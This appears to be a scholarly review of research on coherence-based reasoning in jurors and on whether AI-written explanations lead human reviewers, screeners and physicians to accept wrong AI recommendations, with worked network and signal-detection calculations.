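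A juror could choose a verdict first and make up a story to fit it. To test whether stories affect verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each side's story was to build by presenting its evidence either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order the witnesses had testified at the original trial (witness order). Mock jurors were most likely to convict when the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's in witness order, and least likely when it was the other way round. They remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions, so better memory for one side does not explain the difference.

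An ideal juror would reach the same verdict whatever order the evidence came in, so some of these jurors must have made a mistake. But the experiment doesn't show which ones. Jurors who heard a side's evidence in witness order may have missed real connections that story order would have helped them see. The experiment shows that people favour the side whose story is easier to build, but not whether they also give a coherent story too much weight once they have understood both sides.

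Some defence lawyers tell no story of their own and only attack the prosecution's. Hastie reports that McKenzie, Lee and Chen found that a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story. This is a little surprising, because a second story should make the first one less unique and so reduce confidence in it. Perhaps jurors take a weak defence as a sign that no better one exists.

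### How a slight lead changes the apparent strength of evidence

Theories of *coherence-based reasoning* explain what happens to a juror's opinion of a single piece of evidence as the story takes shape, which the story model largely leaves out. They represent the juror's beliefs as a network. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace coherence-based reasoning to older theories in social psychology, which held that people try to keep their beliefs and attitudes consistent. The older theories never gave a general account of how people do this, but network models did.

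*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) describes a computer program of this kind called ECHO. Each claim is a node with an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). A positive link joins two claims if one helps explain the other, and a negative link joins claims that contradict each other or compete to explain the same thing. Claims that report observations also have a positive link to a special node whose activation is always 1, which gives them some support of their own.

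Every link works in both directions. Evidence raises the activation of a conclusion, and the conclusion raises the activation of the evidence in return. The program updates all the nodes at once, over and over, until they stop changing. For each node it first calculates the net input:

net input = sum of (weight of link × activation of the node at the other end)

Then it calculates the new activation, where *d* is a decay rate that pulls every node back towards 0:

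if net input is positive: new = old × (1 − d) + net input × (1 − old)

if net input is negative: new = old × (1 − d) + net input × (old + 1)

The last factor in each line keeps the activation between −1 and 1.

Suppose the programme officer is choosing between "reject" and "fund". One claim, that the interviewing pace is too fast, supports rejecting the proposal. Another, that the applicants' last survey went well, supports funding it. The two claims have nothing to do with each other, so no link joins them, and the officer finds them equally convincing at first, at 0.20 each. The officer leans slightly towards rejection, so "reject" starts at 0.10 and "fund" at 0. The weights come from a simulation by Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*: 0.10 between a claim and the conclusion it supports, −0.20 between the rival conclusions,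 and a decay rate of 0.05. The first update goes as follows:

- Reject: the net input is 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0 = 0.02, so the new activation is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.113.
- Fund: the net input is 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0, so the activation stays at 0.
- Pace too fast: the net input is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, so the new activation is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.198.
- Last survey went well: the net input is 0.10 × 0 = 0, so the new activation is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.190.

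The two claims now differ by 0.008. In the second update, "fund" drops just below zero because "reject" lowers it more than the good survey raises it. From the third update on, "fund" in turn lowers the claim about the good survey.

| Update | Reject | Fund | Pace too fast | Last survey went well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
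| 10 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.57 | −0.52 | 0.36 | −0.19 |
| Settled | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.62 | −0.62 |

By the end, the officer firmly disbelieves that the last survey went well, without having learned anything new about it. If the officer had leaned towards funding by the same 0.10, the claim about the survey would have ended at 0.62 and the claim about the pace at −0.62. The example leaves out the special node for observations. If the officer had checked the survey's results, a link to that node would have kept the claim about the survey from falling so far.

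### Measuring coherence shifts before and after a verdict

Holyoak and Simon looked for the same pattern in people. They gave 54 students a fictional lawsuit in which a software company, Quest, sued an investor called Smith. Smith had posted a negative message about Quest on an electronic bulletin board, after which Quest's share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, what Smith's motive was, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't.

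Before they heard of the case, the students rated general versions of the arguments on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict, and rated the arguments again. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three-quarters of them chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale.

Before the case, ratings in Quest's favour averaged 0.37 among students who later decided for Quest and −0.20 among those who later decided for Smith. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The opinions also became connected. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive before the case and 20 were afterwards. For example, students at first mildly liked both the newspaper and the telephone comparison, but after deciding, they liked the one that suited their verdict and disliked the other.

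People could have adjusted their ratings afterwards to justify the verdict they had given. To check this, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling on a related case before giving their verdicts. While they waited, the students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. The experimenters then announced that the other judge would not rule after all, and the students gave their verdicts and rated the arguments again. Among the 24 whose verdicts matched their initial leaning, almost the whole shift in ratings had happened before the verdict, and the last two sets of ratings did not differ significantly.

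The experiment shows that people's ratings shift before they announce a final verdict. But the students had stated their leaning just before they rated the arguments, so some may already have privately committed to a side. Six of the 30 later changed sides, which suggests that a leaning wasn't always a firm decision.

The link between ratings and verdicts could also come from sound reasoning. A student who read the case and found Smith's arguments better would rate them higher and decide for Smith, as a careful judge should. Holyoak and Simon addressed this in another experiment by changing one fact. Half of 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second.

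Smith's history is relevant to his motive, but ratings on the other five points moved as well. The two groups started almost level, at 0.01 and −0.27. After the verdict, they averaged −0.71 if Smith had a good history and 0.93 if he had a bad one. The effect was clear for whether the message was true, whether it had caused the bankruptcy, and whether Smith had broken a company rule. The shifts on truth and the company rule could be sensible inferences, since it is reasonable to doubt the word of someone with a record of libel. The most striking prediction was that a bad history would make the internet seem more like a newspaper. Ratings moved in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.12), nor was the difference for free speech (p = 0.28).

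Holyoak and Simon also compared statistical models of these data. In one model, Smith's history affected how participants judged his motive, which affected their verdict, and the verdict affected everything else. This model fitted better than those in which his history affected several arguments directly, through his credibility. With 64 participants, this is moderate support. I put more weight on the changed verdicts and on the three points that clearly moved.

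The students also misremembered what they had first thought. About half an hour later, the experimenters asked them to repeat their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith recalled an average of −0.81, when their original average was −0.34. Those who had decided for Quest recalled 0.16 instead of −0.10. This is another reason to ask reviewers what they believe before they read an explanation.

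Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, applies this research to trials. He argues that jurors come to see the verdict they choose as better supported than it is, and that legal doctrine leads to systematic errors because it overlooks this.

### Knowing that an account is one-sided

Jurors hear both sides, but people reading a model's rationale usually see the case for only one answer. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people allow for one-sided evidence when they know it is one-sided. Students read about six legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 other people who had read both sides' arguments had decided for the plaintiff. Some students got only the background facts, some also got one side's arguments, and some got the facts and both sides' arguments. Those who saw one side's arguments were told repeatedly that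 the 20 people had seen both sides'.

The arguments added no facts to the background, and the other side's reply was easy to guess. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, while those who read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. The gap was larger in a version with actors playing the lawyers on video, where students predicted 12.6 votes after hearing only the plaintiff's side, 7.7 after only the defendant's, and 9.9 after both.

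The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had seen one side gave narrower ranges, averaging 10.4 votes against 11.1 for those who had seen both sides. They should have given wider ranges, because they had to guess what the other side would argue. Their predictions were no more accurate, with an average error of 22 percentage points for students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments and 18 for those who saw only the defendant's, compared with 18 for those who saw both.

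Brenner and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to coherence, since one side's arguments agree with each other and people feel surer when their information is consistent. However, the difference in confidence was small, and the two-sided material was longer as well as more conflicting. The bias in the predictions is better established. It was largest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments, which is when the missing side matters most.

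People seem to know in principle that hearing only one side should make them less confident. In a further experiment, 60% of the students asked said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. These students had first rated how strong the missing arguments were likely to be, and that question alone reduced the gap between the two sides' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. They rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read. So the students probably went wrong mainly because they did not think about the other side unless prompted.

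### Feeling that one understands

A reader can also be convinced by an explanation without having understood it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the mechanism had shown people gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil call this initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories.

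One likely reason is that people mistake a general grasp of a device for knowledge of its parts. Someone who knows that pulling a zip's slider closes the teeth may feel that this explains how a zip works, although it leaves out how the slider closes them. Rozenblit and Keil studied what people thought they already knew, and the participants had not just read someone else's account. A coherent text could make this mistake more likely by making readers feel they had followed every step, or less likely by supplying the steps they lacked.

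### The case for seeking coherence

Some researchers regard coherence-seeking as a sensible way to cope with more information than anyone could process exactly. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, point out that people usually have to judge from many cues that are ambiguous, inconsistent and hard to compare. Coherence-based reasoning turns these cues into a conclusion people can act on, which they would rarely reach if they waited for every cue to agree.

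Thagard regards the ECHO program as an efficient approximation to reasoning with probabilities. Reasoning with exact probabilities about a claim that depends on ten others, each either true or false, may require a separate probability for every combination, or 1,024 in all. Nobody has most of these numbers. A network like ECHO needs only a weight for each link, and a full update takes at most *n* × (*n* − 1) simple calculations for *n* claims. In the applications Thagard reports, larger networks did not need more updates to settle.

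People can also be right to reinterpret one piece of evidence in light of another. Suppose the grant proposal says that "interviewing will proceed in parallel". That would be puzzling with one interviewer but makes sense with three, so an officer who has seen the staffing table should read the sentence differently. Holyoak and Simon say that people often face decisions where every premise is open to dispute, and they do not present two-way reasoning as merely a defect.

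But an efficient method can still be biased, as the worked example shows. The officer's leaning towards rejection made the claim about the pace look stronger, and the stronger claim then increased the leaning, so the officer used the same evidence more than once. Thagard notes that loops of links are no difficulty for ECHO but are a problem for probabilistic networks, where the standard methods have to avoid this repeated counting. A shift is also hard to defend when two claims are connected only because they favour the same decision. For example, the speed of the interviews is no evidence about how the last survey went.

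The defence works best when the claims actually bear on each other and the initial lead comes from good evidence. It is weaker when the lead comes from an account that would have been just as coherent if it were false.

### Predictions for a reviewer who reads the rationale first

The following prediction applies findings about students and mock jurors to a programme officer who reads the grant model's rationale before opening the proposal.

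If the story model applies, we would expect the officer to adopt the rationale as a ready-made story and fit the proposal into it. The officer would spend less time on where the AI model got its figure of one interviewer than on whether the rest follows from it. Afterwards, the officer might also wrongly remember statements as coming from the proposal because they belong to the rationale. An experimenter could test this by asking the officer which statements the proposal contained.

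The costing found the applicants' budget sufficient. According to the network model, an officer who has already read the rationale should rate that costing as weaker evidence than an officer who read the costing first. The experimenter would also need to ask about unrelated evidence that the rationale never mentions, such as the applicants' last survey. If the officer's opinion of the survey falls too, a coherence shift is a better explanation than a reasonable inference from the rationale. The prediction is weaker for the staffing table, because the officer can see directly that it lists three interviewers, and in the network model an observation has support of its own. The shift could also work against the AI, since an officer who distrusts AI systems starts out leaning the other way.

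Brenner and colleagues' results suggest that even after a warning such as "this rationale presents only the case for rejection", the officer would still lean towards rejecting the proposal, and would be more confident than someone who had read the arguments on both sides. The effect should be largest for proposals that are hard to decide on. It should occur even if the rationale adds no facts to those in the proposal, because the legal arguments in their study added none either.

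A rationale that includes a weak objection to its own recommendation may be more persuasive than one with no objection. This prediction is more speculative because it rests on the finding about weak defence stories, and an officer may not respond to a model's weak objection the way jurors respond to a weak defence.

The illusion of explanatory depth suggests that the officer would become less sure of understanding the argument if asked to write down, from memory, how the budget leads to the conclusion that the applicants will overspend. This would probably help most if the officer then noticed that the whole argument depends on the number of interviewers, and looked it up.

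## Do written explanations lead reviewers to accept wrong AI recommendations?

The research on jurors predicts that reviewers who read a coherent rationale will be more inclined to accept its conclusion. Researchers have tested part of this prediction by showing some people an AI recommendation alone and others a recommendation with a written explanation. In most of these experiments, people followed the recommendation more often when they saw an explanation, including when the recommendation was wrong. The results for experienced doctors are mixed. An explanation also adds things other than coherence, such as more text, more facts and a confident tone, so these experiments can't easily show whether coherence is responsible.

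### Screening health innovations

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the experiment closest to the programme officer's job. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for projects with a social purpose, and had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health equity competition. Of the screeners, 72 were experts, meaning they had ties to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 were community screeners. Each screener used a list of criteria to decide whether an entry should advance to the next round. Some criteria concerned measurable facts, and others called for personal judgement.

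OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria that a failed entry did not meet. Screeners saw no AI output in the human-only condition, the recommendation in the black box AI condition, and the recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons in the narrative AI condition. Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions and randomly chose the entries.

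Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. The reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a fail on factual criteria. But when it recommended a fail on subjective criteria, screeners who also read its reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Screeners can check a factual claim against the entry, but they have less evidence for testing a rationale about something subjective, such as whether an idea is original enough.

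The latest version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and colleagues, 2025), reports on 3,002 screening decisions. "Screeners with AI" were 19% more likely to align with its recommendations, especially when rejecting ideas. It is unclear whether this means percentage points. If people working alone agreed with GPT-4 60% of the time, a relative increase of 19% would bring them to 71%, and an increase of 19 points to 79%. "Screeners with AI" also seems to cover both groups that saw recommendations, in which case the 19% is not the effect of the explanations. The 12-point difference is a better guide to that effect, although it comes from the earlier analysis and applies only to subjective criteria.

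Both groups that saw recommendations screened better than people working alone. Adding explanations increased compliance but did not improve quality further. If screeners had mostly been complying with good recommendations, quality should have risen, so the explanations probably also led them to follow some poor ones. Lane and colleagues mention evidence that explanations "may increase rejection of high-potential unconventional solutions", but their abstract gives no figure. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press report on this research, makes the stronger claim that evaluators went against an expert panel and passed up promising innovations. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a creative idea is hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. A "wrong" rejection here is therefore one that experts disagree with, which is a weaker sense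 of "wrong" than in a wrong diagnosis.

Lane and colleagues also found that screeners agreed more with narratives that were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and they suggest that people use coherence as a shortcut. However, they describe only the three conditions as randomised, and GPT-4's narratives apparently varied in consistency without being designed to. An entry that is weak on every criterion will get a consistent narrative, and a careful screener would also reject it more readily, so the entry's quality may explain the agreement. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to write a consistent and an inconsistent narrative for the same entry.

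The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended a fail on factual criteria were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they were shown its reasons. Closer reading may have exposed mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have looked for grounds to overrule it. In an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts scrutinised the AI's suggestions more critically but usually ended up agreeing with it.

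### Changing how persuasive the explanation is

A rationale might increase reliance because of its rhetoric rather than its coherence. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the rhetoric in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge from short profiles either whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o made a prediction for each profile. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations in all three styles were about equally long and easy to read. Everyone judged 20 profiles and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

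Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance, lower accuracy and make people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), and the explanations did not clearly affect how well confidence matched accuracy. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and the persuasive style produced a similar increase that fell just short of significance. Reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive style.

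The tapering counts against the idea that people defer more to an AI when its explanations are more forceful. Readers may have become suspicious of the exaggerated and manipulative language in the extremely persuasive explanations. The tapering could also be chance, because the only significant difference that Marusich and colleagues report is between the neutral explanation and no explanation. Either way, a plain account of how a profile leads to a prediction was enough to increase reliance. The study provides little evidence about coherence, because the researchers changed the tone of the explanations, and a neutral explanation can be just as coherent as an exaggerated one.

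The other analyses were exploratory, so they did not test the registered hypotheses and are more likely to find patterns that are due to chance. In these, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. People took longest to answer after reading an extremely persuasive explanation. About 30% of those who saw only predictions and 31% of those who read neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% of those who read the two persuasive styles, but this difference was not significant.

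Reliance can rise without much change in accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If explanations led people to follow it on 5% more of the profiles it got right and 5% more of those it got wrong, their accuracy would change by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points

A comparison between groups of 80 people could easily miss a difference of that size, so the flat accuracy is compatible with either a small benefit or a small harm.

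Because the explanations were equally long, length cannot explain the differences between styles. It could partly explain the difference between a neutral explanation and none, since Steyvers and colleagues (2025) linked longer explanations to greater confidence. To separate the effect of length from that of reasoning, an experimenter could give another group the prediction with a paragraph of the same length that only restates the profile. If reliance rose just as much in that group, the reasoning would not be what convinced people.

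Some experiments find no significant change in reliance. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analyses written by a language model to an AI's recommendation did not significantly change people's accuracy, how often they accepted wrong advice, or how often they rejected correct advice. This was true whether the analyses appeared one after another or all at once.

### Lay people and physicians

In medicine, both patients and doctors may read an AI's explanation, and they differ greatly in what they can check. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both groups. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about 2 of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also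 saw a heat map of the areas that had contributed to the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. A different model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to justify predictions that had already been made.

Seeing only the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points over their unaided judgements when the AI was right, and lowered it by 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Written explanations increased both effects more than heat maps or similar images did, to 13.4 and 21.1 points. The larger drop when the AI was wrong was statistically significant compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.035).

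GPT-4V rarely invented symptoms. More often, it cited standard warning signs that were only partly present in the photograph or hard to make out. For instance, it justified one false prediction of melanoma by citing the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so lay readers had no obvious reason to object. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative all the explanations were. When the AI was right, lay people improved more with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, even if the dermatologists had rated the explanations poor.

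In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in a photograph, which is much harder than choosing between two options. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 points. Its wrong predictions barely affected accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Accuracy improved less with written explanations than with the prediction alone (17.7 points against 25.8), but the difference was not significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors because they check an explanation against what they already know.

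The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, the AI has misled that physician, but the accuracy score stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" people among them than among the physicians. Deferential participants were right only when the AI was right. This measure has a similar problem. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, a physician who ignores it and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each photograph will get both wrong 78% of the time, and will probably count as deferential. The students may have scored as more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

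The experiments also tested whether it matters when people see the AI's output, which is relevant to an officer who reads the rationale before the proposal. Some participants made a decision before they saw the output, and others saw it from the start. The order did not affect final accuracy. But among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the output first, a larger increase than for any other kind of explanation. This fits the prediction about reading the rationale first, but each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians.

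Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The figures in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint. Other work suggests that explanations do influence doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

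### How far explanations move people's beliefs

Most of these experiments recorded only people's decisions, but Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured beliefs and compared them with what Bayes' rule implies. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw a recommendation from a version of GPT-4 with or without clinical reasons, and divided the points again. They earned more if they put more points on the correct diagnosis, under a scoring rule that rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs. The AI was right 73.4% of the time.

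In the benchmark, *p* is the probability that a student gave the recommended diagnosis beforehand, and *a* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, the student should then believe the recommended diagnosis with probability

(p × a) / [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)/4]

Khanna and colleagues also used this formula in reverse to calculate, from a student's beliefs before and after the recommendation, how accurate the student must have taken the AI to be. When the AI was wrong, the students treated it as 75.8% accurate if it gave no reasons and 79.2% accurate if it gave reasons. When it was right, the figures were 83.9% and 88.2%.

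Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a probability of 5%, and the AI wrongly recommends it. Given the AI's true accuracy, the student should raise that probability to 37%, so even an ideal reasoner would take the wrong recommendation fairly seriously. Based on the two figures for wrong advice, the student would raise it to 40% without reasons and 44% with them. The 37% benchmark assumes that the students knew how accurate the AI was. If they overestimated its accuracy, they would overshoot even without giving the explanation's coherence any special weight.

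According to the paper's main table, explanations raised the average probability assigned to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. The abstract gives slightly smaller effects, and the paper is evidently still a draft. The harm was greatest for students who had started with the correct diagnosis. On average, they gave it 79.9% before receiving wrong advice, then 35.7% if the advice came without reasons and 21.3% if it came with reasons. The wrong advice alone therefore lowered the probability about three times as much as adding reasons did.

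In half of the conditions, the AI gave probabilities for several diagnoses instead of naming one. When the AI was wrong, explanations hurt students' performance more in this format (a loss of 6.6 points) than when the AI named a single diagnosis (3.1 points). Khanna and colleagues suggest that an explanation gives people a story that resolves the uncertainty in the numbers, but they did not test this directly.

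### When an explanation makes checking cheap

An explanation can also help people avoid accepting a wrong recommendation. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Sun counts their work among attempts to reduce overreliance by helping people understand the AI, rather than by making them consider the evidence for themselves.

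A programme officer can check a rationale in a minute if it cites the page with the staffing table, but would need to order a costing if it only says that the pace is unrealistic for rural districts. Few people would do that for every proposal, so most would either trust the model or ignore it. This account fits Lane and colleagues' finding that written reasons increased compliance on subjective criteria but made no difference on factual ones.

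More recent studies with specialists have also found that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received a standard answer from GPT-4, a step-by-step explanation of its diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

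Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists spotting the model's errors more easily. But asking GPT-4 to go step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate, at 80% compared with 75% for the standard answer. The step-by-step group still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, although that left fewer cases in which the format could matter. Radiologists also followed wrong step-by-step advice about as often as wrong standard advice, 30% of the time compared with 25% to 31%. If the explanations had mainly exposed errors, one would expect radiologists to follow wrong step-by-step advice less often. The standard answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included brief reasons, so the study did not strictly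 compare explanations with no explanation.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, following its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should remind people that the first one may be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. GPT-4 also made more mistakes in this format, and they may have been harder to spot. The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations, so length alone does not explain why the lists did worse.

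In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20. This small improvement doesn't show that the dermatologists got better at catching the AI's errors, because following a sufficiently accurate AI more often would also raise their accuracy.

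### Lower thresholds or worse discrimination?

Xu and colleagues' lay participants chose between two answers, so an answer that matched the AI's prediction was right exactly when the AI was right. This makes it possible to estimate their discrimination and acceptance threshold from the reported changes in accuracy. The table assumes that without help, people in both groups would have been right about 70% of the time, close to the overall average, both on photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

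| | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 78% | 83% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 45% | 51% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.32 | −0.49 |

The written explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting the AI's recommendations and hardly changed their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d'). The photographs that fooled the AI may also have been harder for people. If unaided accuracy on those photographs was only 50%, d' is lower in both groups but still hardly differs between them, and the threshold still falls by about 0.19.

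A lower threshold wasn't necessarily a mistake for these participants. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs, so someone who always followed it would have scored 83%, while participants with AI assistance averaged 76%. If only accuracy matters, they trusted the AI too little, and the explanations moved them in the right direction. The same shift could do more harm than good if a tool is wrong more often, or if missing a melanoma is much worse than a false alarm.

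Khanna and colleagues' results also point to a lower threshold. Explanations raised the accuracy that students attributed to the AI by 4.3 points when it was right and 3.4 points when it was wrong, so students trusted it more in both cases. The researchers claim that students also got worse at telling right advice from wrong, but they measure this by the difference between how much students changed their minds after right and after wrong advice. That difference falls according to the paper's text but rises according to the notes to one of its tables. Students also have more reason to change their minds after wrong advice, because it more often contradicts what they believed before.

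The best sign that explanations worsen discrimination comes from Marusich and colleagues' exploratory analysis, where people who read them distinguished less between right and wrong predictions. This finding needs a replication that tests it as a main hypothesis. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, written explanations made laypeople's confidence a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. Physicians' confidence, by contrast, hardly tracked their accuracy when they worked without the AI (a correlation of 0.08) but tracked it moderately with written explanations (0.49). Written explanations may therefore make laypeople falsely sure of an answer but help doctors judge when to be cautious. Lane and colleagues' results don't show whether discrimination got worse, because extra compliance without better quality could come from a lower threshold for accepting recommendations,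 worse discrimination or both.

### What these experiments show about coherence

Only Lane and colleagues related reliance to the consistency of an explanation, and they did not vary consistency independently of the entries. Most of the other experiments compared an explanation with none, or one style or format with another. Coherence could explain an effect in those comparisons, but so could length, useful information, a confident tone or the impression that the AI had done some work.

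Xu and colleagues propose an explanation based on coherence. They suggest that a written account gives lay people "a cohesive and seemingly complete diagnostic story", and that readers then reinterpret what they see to fit it. Someone who has read that a mole has an irregular border may start to see an ambiguous border as irregular. That would be a coherence shift like the ones Holyoak and Simon found in their mock legal cases. But the participants rated only their confidence in the diagnosis, so we don't know whether reading the account changed how they saw the mole.

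An experimenter could easily test for a coherence shift by asking people to rate the border, colour and symmetry of a mole before and after they read an explanation that mentions only the border. A change in the border rating alone might mean the explanation had drawn their attention to something real. If the colour and symmetry ratings also moved towards the diagnosis, a coherence shift would be more likely. The experimenter would also need a version of the explanation whose parts fit together less well. Two experiments from 2025, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Danry and colleagues, come closer to this test because the researchers deliberately gave people flawed explanations.

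## What do reviewers do when an explanation conflicts with itself or with the evidence?

Suppose the grant model's rationale says that the budget pays for one interviewer and, two sentences later, that the interviewers will divide the villages between them. The programme officer could notice this contradiction without opening the proposal, but would have to check the staffing table to see that it lists three interviewers. Unlike the contradiction, the conflict with the table doesn't make the rationale less coherent, so only a conflict with outside evidence can show whether reviewers give coherence more weight than that evidence. However, researchers know more about contradictions inside explanations.

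### Explanations that contradict themselves

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants took contradictions as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable and looked for sources to check what it told them. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults to measure how much explanations, contradictions and sources affect people's answers.

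Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, helped by an invented AI system called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants did not learn how often Theta was right or how well they were doing. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why Theta's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

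The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Wrong answers to such questions look more plausible than right ones, and when Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong. The last two columns of the table come from applying the signal detection formulas to the group averages. A negative d' means that people did worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

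| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

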